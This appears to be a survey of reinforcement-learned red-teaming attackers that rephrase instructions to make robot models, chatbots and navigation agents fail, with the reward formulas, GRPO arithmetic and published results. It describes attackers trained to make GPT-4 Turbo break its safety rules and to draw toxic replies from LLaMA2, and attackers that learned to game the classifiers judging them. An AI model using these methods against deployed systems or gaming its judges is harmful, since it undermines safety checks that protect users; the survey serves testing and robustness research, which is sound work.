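# Reinforcement-learned attackers that find instructions on which robots fail

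## Instruction-following robots and attackers trained by reward

Robots that take commands in ordinary language often carry out a household task under one wording and fail at it under another. For example, Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, tested a robot model called π0.5 on a simulated stove. It succeeded in all 50 attempts when the command was "switch on the stove", but in only one of 50 when the command was "switch on the hot plate".

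No one can list every way a person might word a request to a robot, so researchers search for the wordings that fail. This is usually called red teaming, which means deliberately looking for inputs on which a system fails so that its developers can measure or repair the failures. People can do it by hand, or a general-purpose language model can propose rephrasings. Some groups have instead trained a model for the job by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. This model, the attacker, writes or edits a command. The robot model under test, the target, tries to carry it out, and the attacker's reward goes up when the target fails. The target's weights stay fixed.

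### What the target takes in and puts out

The target is usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design. A vision encoder turns the images into vectors, and an adapter passes these to a large language model, which also reads the instruction. Some VLAs then add "action tokens" to the language model's vocabulary, so that the network outputs small movements the way a chatbot outputs words. Others attach a separate network, called an action expert, that generates continuous movements. OpenVLA, a widely used open model with about 7 billion parameters, uses action tokens (Karnik, Hong and colleagues, 2024, *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*).

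Developers mostly train these networks by behavioural cloning, which means imitation of recorded demonstrations. A person steers the arm through a task by remote control, a computer records the images and movements, and the recording gets a sentence that describes the task. Training then makes the person's movements more probable, given the images and the sentence. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, write the quantity to minimise as

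L(θ) = −E [ Σₜ log π(a*ₜ | images so far, x, earlier movements; θ) ]

where π is the VLA, θ its weights, a*ₜ the person's movement at step t, and x the sentence. The sum runs over the steps of one recording and the average E over all recordings. For wording, the thing to notice is x. It enters the formula only in the form the dataset happens to contain, and no term asks for the same movement under a different sentence with the same meaning. If the robot generalises from "stove" to "hot plate", it does so because the language model inside it already treated the words as near neighbours and the training on movements left that intact.

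Robot datasets rarely word the same instruction in more than one way. Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation* that LIBERO, a benchmark used in much of this research, has one instruction per task. DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, has at most three per recording, and Bridge, another such collection, has one. Wanna and colleagues found that the RT-1 dataset holds more than 3.7 million instructions, but only 577 are distinct, and together they use 49 different words. In Bridge, 1.4% of the instructions are distinct, compared with 99.8% in Alpaca, a dataset for training chatbots. Fewer than 1% of the robot commands contain a negation.

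The audit by Wanna and colleagues is descriptive, and they note that earlier results do not isolate linguistic diversity as a cause. Two other findings suggest that training on more phrasings reduces the sensitivity but does not eliminate it. Kirouane, Giaples and Petrocheilos, whom Watts and Cui cite, report that training on seven phrasings per task roughly halves it. Watts and Cui themselves tested a version of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, that its developers had trained on rephrased instructions to reduce this sensitivity. That training produced a 20% relative improvement on naturally phrased requests, but single edits still changed the success rate by up to 61 points, and changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised it by 44.

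### Rollouts, success checks and LIBERO

Researchers measure all this in rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task, usually in a simulator. The simulator sets out the objects, varying their positions slightly between attempts. The target receives the images and the instruction and outputs a movement, the simulator computes how the movement changes the scene, and the target receives new images. This repeats until the task is done or the rollout reaches its step limit. Wu and colleagues found that π0.5 ran for about 105 steps on average on one group of short LIBERO tasks and about 346 on the long ones. Because each rollout takes so many steps, rollouts are the most computationally demanding part of the method.

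The success check is the program that decides whether the task was done, using the simulator's state rather than the video. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) defines each goal as a list of logical statements, such as Open(X) for a drawer or On(A, B) for a bowl on a plate, and ends the simulation when all of them hold. Details vary between benchmarks. Watts and Cui count a LIBERO rollout as a success if the goal holds at any step before the limit, but they score tasks in SIMPLER, a simulator that replicates real robot set-ups, by the state at the 60th frame. A robot that puts a carrot on a plate and then knocks it off would pass under the first rule but could fail under the second.

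The success check also tests for the original task's goal, whatever instruction the target robot received. If an attacker replaces "turn on the stove" with "leave the stove off", the check records a failure when the robot obeys.

LIBERO contains 130 simulated household manipulation tasks. Liu and colleagues took sentence templates from descriptions of everyday human activities and filled in objects from the simulator to produce commands such as "open the middle drawer of the cabinet", "put the bowl on the plate" and "turn on the stove". (*Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025) lists many of them.) Each task comes with 50 demonstrations that people recorded by controlling the robot remotely. Three suites, called Spatial, Object and Goal, have ten tasks each. In Spatial, the robot must tell apart two identical bowls by their position.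 In Object, it must handle a different item in each task. In Goal, the objects and their arrangement stay the same, and only what the robot should do with them changes. The remaining 100 tasks consist of 90 short ones and ten long ones, which form the Long suite.

The Goal suite matters most for research on wording because all ten of its tasks begin from the same scene, so the robot can identify its task only from the instruction. In the other suites, a robot can often recognise the task from the picture alone, and some targets then ignore the instruction altogether.

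LIBERO-Para is a set of paraphrases for the Goal tasks. According to *CoBoVLA* (2026), models with success rates of 97–99% on the standard instructions fall to 46–76% on the paraphrases. Those figures come from several papers with different test protocols, and the protocol alone can change a score. SmolVLA, a small model, scored 92 on the standard instructions under one protocol and 83 under another, from the same starting states. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), which ran its models over three random seeds, found a similar spread on LIBERO-Para, from 51% to 82%.

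In one experiment on LIBERO-Goal, *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compared runs under an original instruction and its paraphrase, in otherwise identical conditions. Replacing a single internal feature removed 96.8% of the difference between the predicted movements and raised the success rate from 60% to 96%. The paper suggests that the language part of the model still identifies the task correctly from the paraphrase, but the part that produces movements mishandles that information. If this holds for other VLAs, a robot's failure on a paraphrase is weak evidence that it did not understand the sentence, and better evidence that it did not turn that understanding into the right movements.

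### The attacker's objective

The search for failing words can now take a precise form. Let x stand for what the attacker sees: the original instruction and perhaps a picture of the scene. The attacker is a language model with weights ψ, and it gives every possible instruction c a probability p(c | x; ψ). The target, run on c from varied starting positions, fails at some rate F(c) between 0 and 1. A penalty P(c) is zero when c is an ordinary rewording of the task, and grows when c is gibberish or describes a different task. The reward is

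R(c) = F(c) − λ P(c)

where the number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Training looks for the weights that make the average reward as large as possible:

J(ψ) = Σ p(c | x; ψ) R(c), summed over all instructions c.

Actual systems define the reward terms differently. In SABER, the failure term is 1 or 0, based on a single attacked rollout, and the penalty grows with the number of characters the attacker changes and the number of editing steps it uses. Such a penalty keeps edits small, but a small edit can still change the task. For example, replacing "open" with "close" changes only a few characters but reverses what the robot is told to do.

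To increase J, one needs to know how it changes with ψ. Here the set-up has a convenient property. Once the attacker has written the command, what happens next depends on the robot, the scene and the command, and no longer on the attacker's weights. So R(c) does not contain ψ, and the derivative falls only on the probabilities. Since the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p,

∇J = Σ p(c | x; ψ) R(c) ∇ log p(c | x; ψ) = E [ R(c) ∇ log p(c | x; ψ) ].

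This is the policy gradient. The right-hand side is an average over the attacker's output, so we can estimate it by sampling a few instructions, running the target on each, and updating the attacker to make each instruction more probable in proportion to its reward. The gradient of log p is the same one computed when training any language model.

In an illustrative version of the stove example, the attacker can write only two commands. It writes "switch on the hot plate" with probability 0.1 and "switch on the stove" with probability 0.9, and a single weight, the log-odds of "hot plate", controls the choice. The robot's failure rates on these commands are 0.98 and 0, respectively. For "hot plate", the gradient of log p is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The other command contributes nothing because its reward is zero. The policy gradient is therefore 0.1 × 0.98 × 0.9, or about 0.088. Because it is positive,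 the weight goes up, and a step of size 10 raises the probability of "hot plate" from 10% to about 21%. After a few more steps, the attacker writes the "hot plate" command almost every time.

The robot appears in this calculation only as the number 0.98, so the attacker can be trained without differentiating through the VLA, the simulator's physics or the success check. This matters because a check that returns 0 or 1 has no slope to follow, and words do not vary continuously. Such an attacker is black-box, meaning it needs the target's behaviour but not its weights or gradients. However, it learns only from the commands it samples. If "hot plate" had started with a probability of one in a million, the attacker would probably never have tried it.

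### GRPO, with numbers

Raw rewards make a noisy training signal. If most commands for some task cause failures, the attacker strengthens all of them, good and mediocre alike. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward and to strengthen only what beats it. This leaves the gradient unchanged on average, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and so E[∇ log p] is zero. Older methods train a second network to predict the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which came out of work on language models that solve mathematics problems, does without one. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares them with each other. The score that results, called the advantage, is

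Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + δ)

where rᵢ is the reward of output i. *OR Else* (2026) explains δ as a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the attacker writes four versions of "turn on the stove" and the target fails on one of them. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25, and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The instruction that caused the failure gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The update makes the failing wording more probable and the three harmless ones less so. (Software that uses the sample formula for the standard deviation, dividing by three where the calculation above divides by four, gets 0.5, and advantages of +1.5 and −0.5.)

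If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system for mathematical reasoning, reports that this problem grew as its model improved, because more and more groups were entirely correct and stopped contributing to training. The system therefore keeps sampling until the batch holds only groups with mixed results. An attacker can face the same problem early in training, when a strong target may succeed under all four wordings, and again later, when the target may fail under all four.

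The penalty term complicates this because it can produce large advantages even when the target succeeds on all four instructions. If the penalties alone give rewards of −0.1, −0.2, −0.1 and −0.4, the mean is −0.2, the standard deviation is about 0.12, and the advantages are +0.82, 0, +0.82 and −1.63. These full-sized signals teach the attacker only to edit less. They are large because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points to this bias for groups in which nearly every answer is right or nearly every answer is wrong. In a group of 16 with one failure, the instruction that caused the failure gets an advantage of +3.87, more than twice what it would get in a group of four. If that failure was a fluke, the attacker still makes a large update towards that instruction.

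GRPO also restrains the attacker in two ways. It compares each word's new probability with the old one and removes the incentive to move the ratio outside a narrow band, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. It also penalises the attacker for drifting away from the language model it started as. *DAPO* drops this penalty, since a model learning long mathematical arguments has to move far from its starting point. An attacker has more reason to keep it, because its starting point is ordinary language and its commands should still sound like something a person would say. *DAPO* also shows that the band holds back rare words. A word with probability 0.01 can climb only to 0.012 in one update, whereas the band doesn't limit how far a word at 0.9 can rise. Rare words are therefore slow to catch up with likely ones. In attackers this contributes to mode collapse, the tendency to repeat a few successful outputs, which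 *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming* (Tong, He and colleagues, 2026) treats as the main weakness of the standard method.

### When a failure is informative

A high reward shows that the success check recorded a failure. This is evidence about how the robot handles language only if the instruction was valid, the robot succeeds under the plain wording, and the failure recurs over repeated rollouts.

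A valid instruction still describes the original task, and the robot could physically carry it out in the scene. Karnik and colleagues set nearly the same requirement, which they call feasibility: the objects must be there, and the robot must have been trained to do the task. This can be hard to judge because the same wording may be clear in one scene and ambiguous in another. In one of their examples, a robot obeys "Open the drawer" but fails on "Grip the handle gently and pull it towards yourself". The longer command is a fair test if the drawer has the only handle in view, but if there is also a cupboard door with a handle, pulling the wrong one would be an understandable mistake. Similarly, Srikanth and colleagues describe a robot that obeys "push Coke can" but may fail on "gently nudge the soda can!", which is ambiguous if there are two cans on the table. Watts and Cui checked their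 results for this problem by hand. Of 23 sets of wordings for π0.5 with statistically significant differences, they discarded eight because a general noun such as "bottle" could have meant more than one object and the robot did worse with the vaguer wording. Their study aimed to preserve meaning, whereas an attacker rewarded for failure is not trained to do so unless the penalty requires it.

Comparing against the plain wording avoids crediting the attacker with failures that would have happened anyway. When Srikanth and colleagues tested the robot model GR00T N1.6 on the original LIBERO-Goal instructions, it succeeded on 77% of rollouts, so 23% failed with no attacker involved. Wu and colleagues build this comparison into training by giving the attacker the failure reward only if the target succeeds in a rollout with the clean instruction and then fails with the edited one.

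With one rollout on each side, though, an edit can earn the reward by chance. If a target succeeds 80% of the time and an edit makes no difference, the clean rollout succeeds and the edited one fails with probability 0.8 × 0.2, so the edit earns the full reward 16% of the time. For a target that succeeds 97% of the time, the figure is about 3%, which is a good reason to attack strong targets.

The plain wording of a command is not always the one that works. Watts and Cui found a case in which π0.5 succeeded every time on "fire up the stove" but only 6% of the time on "turn on the stove". An attacker that started from the second command would find many failures, but its rewording would not have caused them.

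### How many rollouts

Repetition is necessary because the same command can succeed from one starting position and fail from another. The failures in n rollouts are like heads in n tosses of a biased coin. If the true failure rate is p, the measured rate has a standard error of

√( p (1 − p) / n )

and lands within about two standard errors of the truth 95% of the time. For p = 0.5 and n = 5 the standard error is √(0.25 / 5) = 0.22. A wording that fails exactly half the time can thus easily show one failure in five, or four. Ten rollouts bring the standard error down to 0.16, which is still a range from about 19% to 81%. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many rollouts.

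| Rollouts | Standard error if the true failure rate is 50% | Range that holds 95% of measured rates | True failure rate at which no failure at all still turns up 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 points | 6–94% | 45% |
| 10 | 16 points | 19–81% | 26% |
| 15 | 13 points | 25–75% | 18% |
| 50 | 7 points | 36–64% | 6% |
| 72 | 6 points | 38–62% | 4% |

Studies cover this whole range. Watts and Cui ran each wording 50 times on π0.5 and, for nearly all tasks, 72 times on π0. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on training robot models, not attacking them, also runs 50 rollouts per LIBERO instruction. Wu and colleagues tested their attacker with 15 rollouts per suite, five on each of three tasks. Srikanth and colleagues made ten attempts per wording on a physical robot, where every attempt takes time and someone has to reset the table.

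Small samples are enough to show a very large effect. The stove result, 50 out of 50 for one command and 1 out of 50 for the other, is very unlikely to be chance, since the 95% intervals run from 93% to 100% and from near zero to 11%. On the physical robot, Srikanth and colleagues saw 9 successes in 10 for the original command and none in 10 for one rewording, which is also a clear difference. Another rewording succeeded 5 times in 10, but two equally good wordings would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in seven. In the SABER results for π0.5, the fall of 6.7 points on the Spatial suite is one rollout out of 15, while the fall of 46.7 points on Goal is seven rollouts, which would rarely happen by chance.

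Searching makes the problem worse, because an attacker tries many wordings and keeps the ones that score. Suppose a robot fails 20% of the time regardless of the instruction. It has about a 6% chance of failing three or more times in five rollouts, so about 58 of 1,000 harmless wordings would appear to make it fail more often than not. With ten rollouts and a threshold of at least six failures, about six would. Watts and Cui compared 426 pairs of wordings on π0.5 in their own search, at the 5% significance level and without correcting for the number of comparisons, and calculate that about 21 significant differences would be expected by chance.

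This noise is tolerable during training. The plain policy gradient is correct on average even when each reward comes from one rollout, and a lucky wording loses its advantage as the attacker samples it again. But a published failure rate is likely to be too high if it comes from the same rollouts that selected the wording, so the selected wordings need new rollouts, preferably from starting positions not used in the search. Watts and Cui did this when they looked for the commands on which π0 does best. They chose the best commands on 18 arrangements of the objects, with 36 rollouts per command, and ran them again on six other arrangements, 72 times each. The gain over the original instructions was the same.

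## Reward-trained attackers for chatbots

Reward-trained attackers began with chatbots. To learn what made a chatbot offensive, developers before 2022 mostly paid people to provoke it, which limited the number and variety of failures they could find. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) instead trained a second language model to provoke the chatbot, using reinforcement learning. Most later chatbot attackers are variations on their design.

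### Questions about being invisible

The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind released in 2021. The attacker was also Gopher, with a different prompt. The judge was a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher that the researchers had fine-tuned to recognise offensive language. The attacker wrote a question, the target replied, and the judge estimated the probability r that the reply was offensive. The attacker's reward was −log(1 − r), which is 0.69 when r is 0.5 and 4.6 when r is 0.99. If the attacker's text had no question mark, the reward was −3.

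Reinforcement learning came last in the procedure. Perez and colleagues first gave Gopher the opening of a list of "questions to ask someone" and sampled half a million continuations. Of these, 3.7% drew offensive replies, which already made more than 18,000 failures. They then fine-tuned Gopher on the questions that had worked, and reinforcement learning started from the result. A penalty held the attacker close to that starting point. It was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

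KL(p ‖ p₀) = Σ p(c) log( p(c) / p₀(c) ),

where p(c) is the probability that the attacker writes the text c, and p₀(c) is the probability under the starting model. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as the attacker favours text that the starting model would rarely write. The penalty had a weight α in the training loss and the reinforcement learning term had 1 − α. Perez and colleagues tried three values of α:

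| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Overlap between questions (Self-BLEU) | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Fine-tuning on questions that worked | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.40 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.30 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
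| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences a question shares with the others, so a high score means repetition. At α = 0.40 the attacker was about as effective and as varied as the people. Lowering α to 0.30 tripled its success rate, but 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible". These were versions of "If you were invisible, what would you do?", and they repeatedly exposed the same real weakness, the chatbot's tendency to reply about spying on people or getting away with things.

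### Why one failure is enough

This is mode collapse, and it follows from the objective. The attacker maximises its average reward, and an average can't exceed its largest term. If "switch on the hot plate" makes a robot fail every time, an attacker that writes only that command already has the highest possible score. Alternating between 20 such commands would earn the same score, so the attacker would gain nothing by finding the other 19.

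That explains why nothing pushes the attacker towards variety, but not why it loses the variety it starts with. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, supply the missing step. They consider an idealised learner that follows the exact gradient and has a separate adjustable score for each output. For any two outputs i and j,

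d/dt log( pᵢ / pⱼ ) = pᵢ Aᵢ − pⱼ Aⱼ,

where the advantage A is an output's reward minus the current average. Because each advantage is multiplied by the output's own probability, the learner reinforces common outputs more than equally good rare ones.

For example, let an attacker write "switch on the hot plate" 20% of the time, "switch on the cooker" 10% and "switch on the stove" 70%. The robot always fails on the first two and never on the third. The average reward is 0.3, so both failing commands have an advantage of 0.7, but their terms in the equation are 0.14 and 0.07. One update with a step size of 10 changes the probabilities to about 74%, 18% and 8%. "Hot plate" was twice as likely as "cooker" and is now four times as likely. After another update the ratio is about six. The drift slows down as "stove" disappears, but nothing reverses it. (A real language model shares its weights between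 commands, so it won't follow this equation exactly.)

The KL penalty does push back. If it has weight β against the reward, the best possible attacker is

p*(c) = p₀(c) exp( R(c) / β ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives this formula and concludes that such a model can't collapse completely, since every output the starting model could produce keeps some probability. In practice that can be very little. Take two commands that were equally likely at the start, with failure rates of 100% and 80%. At β = 0.1 the attacker prefers the first by about 7 to 1, at β = 0.05 by 55 to 1, and at β = 0.01 by nearly 500 million to 1. A strong penalty preserves variety by keeping the attacker close to a model that was never good at finding failures, which is the trade-off in the table above.

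Attackers built with newer models and training methods can still lose variety. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker with GRPO, rewarding only success, and measured how much its attacks on the same test request differed in meaning. After 24 updates, this spread had fallen to 61–63% of its initial value in three runs, while the success rate had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs the spread first grew, in one case to 1.66 times its initial value, so an early check would have suggested that training made the attacker more varied. The experiment covered only 26 requests and had no comparison group with a different reward, so it shows that the attacks became less varied but not why.

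Tava also retrained the target to resist the attacks it had seen. A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), found that retraining the target only delayed the loss of diversity in the attacks. By the 24th iteration, they were no more diverse than attacks against a fixed target.

### Rewards for novelty

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, changed what the attacker is paid for. Their objective is

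E[ R(c) − β log( p(c) / p₀(c) ) − λ_E log p(c) + λ₁ B₁(c) + λ₂ B₂(c) ].

The first two terms are the reward and the KL penalty. The third, an entropy bonus, pays more for text that the attacker itself considers unlikely, and so favours randomness. The two B terms pay for novelty by comparing c with everything the attacker has written so far during training:

B₁(c) = − Σₙ SelfBLEU(c, n)

B₂(c) = − Σ cos( φ(c), φ(c′) ), summed over all earlier texts c′.

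B₁ counts shared sequences of n words, for several values of n. In B₂, φ(c) is an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model assigns to a sentence. Sentences with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. "Turn on the stove" and "switch on the hot plate" share only the sequence "on the", so B₁ counts the second as new. B₂ gives it much less credit for novelty because the meaning is nearly the same.

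Hong and colleagues used GPT-2 as the attacker, with 137 million parameters, which was small even for 2024. In one test it added words to film reviews so that another GPT-2 would continue them offensively. The novelty rewards made the attacks more varied at about the same success rate. Against two chatbots, GPT2-alpaca and Dolly-v2-7B, they also raised the success rate, presumably because an attacker that keeps exploring finds failures that a repetitive one never samples. Other ways of adding variety did less. A heavier KL penalty made the attacker less effective, sampling at a higher temperature helped somewhat, and the entropy bonus alone hardly changed the results. An attacker can choose quite randomly and still repeat a handful of old questions, because randomness doesn't take earlier attempts into account.

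In the paper's best-known result, this small attacker found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from LLaMA2-7b-chat, a model whose developers had trained it to avoid such replies and had measured a toxicity rate of 0% on a standard set of prompts. The printed examples weaken this result somewhat. Asked about its best time playing college football, the model replied that college football is "not a valid or safe sport", and the classifier gave this a 51% probability of being toxic. Another reply, scored at 85%, said that a child cannot do anything for a parent. These replies are wrong and a little rude, but few readers would call them toxic, so the attacker had partly learned what misleads the classifier.

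### A threshold in place of a maximum

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, argue that maximising the classifier's score causes both problems. A reply that scores 0.96 is hardly more useful to a tester than one that scores 0.83, yet the attacker gives up variety to get from one to the other, and the last few points are where it is most likely to be exploiting quirks of the classifier. They therefore ask only that the average score s(c) reach a threshold, say 0.7, and let the attacker maximise novelty subject to that. If N(c) stands for the novelty rewards together with the KL and entropy terms, training maximises

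E[ N(c) + μ ( s(c) − 0.7 ) ].

The multiplier μ is never negative. During training, it rises while the attacker's average score is below 0.7, which gives success more weight, and falls once the average is above 0.7. A similar constraint keeps the text readable.

Zhao and colleagues also found a flaw in the novelty reward for meaning. It compares a new attack with the whole history, and once the history is long, one more entry barely affects the comparison. If an attacker finds an unusual sentence that is far from the other 10,000, it can write the sentence again and collect almost the same reward. DiveR-CT compares each attack only with its k nearest neighbours in the history:

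B(c) = − (1/k) Σ cos( φ(c), φ(c′) ), summed over the k most similar earlier texts.

With k = 16, the value they used, the first repetition accounts for a sixteenth of the score, and after 16 copies the sentence has no novelty left.

They compared the methods at matched success rates because an attacker can always increase variety by succeeding less often. At 87–89% success, a diversity score based on shared word sequences was 0.04 for plain reinforcement learning, 0.57 for the curiosity rewards and 0.75 for DiveR-CT. The average distance between meanings was 0.03, 0.36 and 0.38, so the curiosity rewards accounted for nearly all the gain on that measure. When both of the latter methods aimed for about 69% success, the word-based scores were 0.80 for the curiosity rewards and 0.83 for DiveR-CT. Much of the benefit thus comes from accepting a lower success rate, which either method can do, though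 DiveR-CT reached its chosen rate more reliably. When a second classifier not used in training judged the attacks, the success rate of plain reinforcement learning fell sharply and that of DiveR-CT fell less.

### Separate goals and repeated attempts

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) relied only partly on the attacker to find varied attacks. A language model first writes a long list of goals, each with its own test. One harmless goal is to make the target recommend daily exercise when the user asked about something else, and another language model tests for this by answering a yes/no question about whether the reply urges exercise. The attacker receives one goal at a time, along with a simple example attack. Part of its reward depends on staying close to the example, so different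 examples should lead to different attacks.

Attacks on different goals can still follow one formula, so the attacker also makes several attempts at the same goal, five during training and ten in the tests. It sees its earlier attempts, and from the second one on it earns a reward for differing from the most similar of them:

D(c_T) = 1 − max cos( φ_style(c_t), φ_style(c_T) ), over earlier attempts t < T.

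To compute φ_style, Beutel and colleagues take the embeddings of all the goals in a batch, find the directions they span, and subtract each attack embedding's components along those directions. The remainder should reflect the attack's phrasing more than its goal. They multiply the rewards instead of adding them, so the attacker can't neglect any one of them. An attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for novelty has the same sum as one that scores 0.5 on both, but their products are 0.09 and 0.25.

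The attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5 and the target was GPT-4 Turbo. In the test that tried to make it break its safety rules, Beutel and colleagues found:

| Attacker | Success | Overall diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, without training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, trained on one attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
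| Separate goals, trained on several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, with the reward for style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The separate goals clearly helped, but mostly not by making the attacker pursue them. The success column is based on a general moderation system. On the goal-specific tests, the attacker trained on one attempt succeeded 15% of the time, and those trained on several attempts succeeded 3% of the time. The attackers had learned to produce what the moderation system counted as success and largely ignored their assigned goals. Results also varied considerably between training runs, most for the curiosity rewards, whose 69% result has a spread of 42 points.

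Beutel and colleagues add that the curiosity attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader, despite their diversity scores. *PIPETTE* (2026), which studies hidden instructions aimed at AI agents, found the same problem with more recent methods. Attackers rewarded for success or for varied text still settled on a few strategies. To address this, *PIPETTE* rewards coverage of strategies directly.

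A more radical option is to replace the average reward. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) trains an attacker to write each attack with a probability proportional to its reward, so equally good attacks should be equally common. Sinha and colleagues get a similar result within GRPO by dividing each reward by the output's share of the group. If three of four samples are "hot plate", one is "cooker" and all four make the robot fail, ordinary GRPO learns nothing from the group because the rewards are equal. The divided rewards are 1.33 for each "hot plate" and 4 for "cooker", which give advantages of −0.58 and +1.73, so the rarer command becomes more likely. Dividing rewards this way requires a rule for when two outputs count as the same, because free text rarely repeats word for word. Proportional sampling can also favor weak attacks when there are many of them. A thousand commands that each make the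 robot fail 5% of the time would together get 50 times the probability of one command that always makes it fail.

### An attacker for goals it has not seen

All of these attackers learned against a judge that was available during training. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (April 2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA asked whether an attacker could learn a general skill and apply it to a new goal described in a sentence. They had a large model write specific examples of each goal, ways to disguise the request, and five yes/no questions for a judge. They then used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, on some 36,000 prompts built from this material. A successful attack received a reward of 1, a failed one 0, and output in the wrong format −0.2.

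The attacker succeeded 85% of the time on the goals used in training, up from 34% for the same model without the training. On unseen goals, such as getting a model to import software packages that do not exist, it succeeded 29% of the time, up from 21%, so only some of the skill carried over. The two sets of results are not strictly comparable, because separate detection programs scored the unseen goals, and every attacker scored zero on some of them because the prompts had drifted away from what the detectors tested for. The attacker was also chosen by its results on the training goals, which was not ideal, since another version, trained against a different target, reached 38% on the unseen ones. For some goals, success peaked early in training and then declined, which suggests overfitting.

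The trained model's attacks were slightly less varied than the untrained model's. Adding a diversity reward improved variety and success on unseen goals in one configuration, but training collapsed in another. In earlier trials by Padmakumar and colleagues with a single goal and a simple detector, the attacker learned to copy the example in its prompt or to make a vague request that happened to trigger the detector. They saw little of this when they used many goals and detailed questions.

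### From replies to rollouts

The method is far slower on robots because every attack needs a rollout. Each of Tava's updates used 1,536 attacks, and a whole run used 36,864, but each attack needed only one short reply and one judgement. π0.5 takes roughly 105 steps on short LIBERO tasks, so the same run would need almost 4 million robot steps. On a physical robot, at one minute per attempt including the reset, it would take nearly 26 days of nonstop operation. At that rate, the half a million questions that Perez and colleagues generated before training their attacker would take most of a year. A robot attacker therefore has to learn from far fewer trials, and mode collapse wastes more time because each repeated attack uses up a rollout.

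The outcome is also a physical event, so a program can check it without interpreting language. If the drawer is open, the success check will report it as open however the instruction is worded, which closes the loophole that probably inflated the count of 196 prompts. But the check gives no partial credit, only a yes or no, whereas a text classifier can score one failed attack at 0.1 and another at 0.3, and the attacker can use that difference to work towards a success. The attacker can also still cheat by changing the task.

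Finally, an attack can succeed without hostile or strange wording. Chatbots, too, can give offensive replies to harmless questions, and at most a fifth of the questions from the reward-trained attackers of 2022 were offensive. But a chatbot tester may also use hostile prompts, because some users are hostile, and may move to any topic, while a robot tester needs commands that all ask for the same ordinary task. This makes the usual novelty rewards risky, because the easiest way to write a command whose meaning is far from "turn on the stove" is to ask for something else. Beutel and colleagues' style measure looks like a better fit, since it is meant to remove what an attack asks for before comparing how it is phrased. But it rewards only difference, so it could not replace the penalty for invalid instructions.

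## DR-Attacker: swapping words to mislead a navigating agent

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Reinforced Instruction Attacker for Robust Vision-Language Navigation*, trained an attacker against an agent that navigates a house by following written directions. Their system, DR-Attacker (for Dynamic Reinforced Instruction Attacker), grew out of research on fooling text classifiers and is much simpler than the chatbot attackers. At every step of the walk, it replaces one word of the directions rather than writing its own sentences, and its reward depends on where the agent goes. Lin and colleagues also trained the agent to withstand the attacks, so the target's weights do not stay fixed here.

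### The navigation task

Researchers call the task vision-and-language navigation. In its standard benchmark, Room-to-Room (R2R), the agent receives about 29 words of directions, such as "Leave the bedroom, walk past the sofa and wait by the stairs", and follows them through a scanned copy of a real house. The house is a graph of viewpoints. At each viewpoint the agent sees 36 images covering its surroundings, and it either moves to a neighbouring viewpoint or stops. It succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the goal. R2R has 7,189 routes with three sets of directions each, and researchers report results separately for houses seen in training and unseen ones.

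People reach the goal 86% of the time, according to *Which way is 'right'?* (Hahn, Raj and Rehg, 2023). EnvDrop, the navigator design that DR-Attacker targets, reached it about 52% of the time in unseen houses. Navigators have improved considerably since then, and *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 81.9%.

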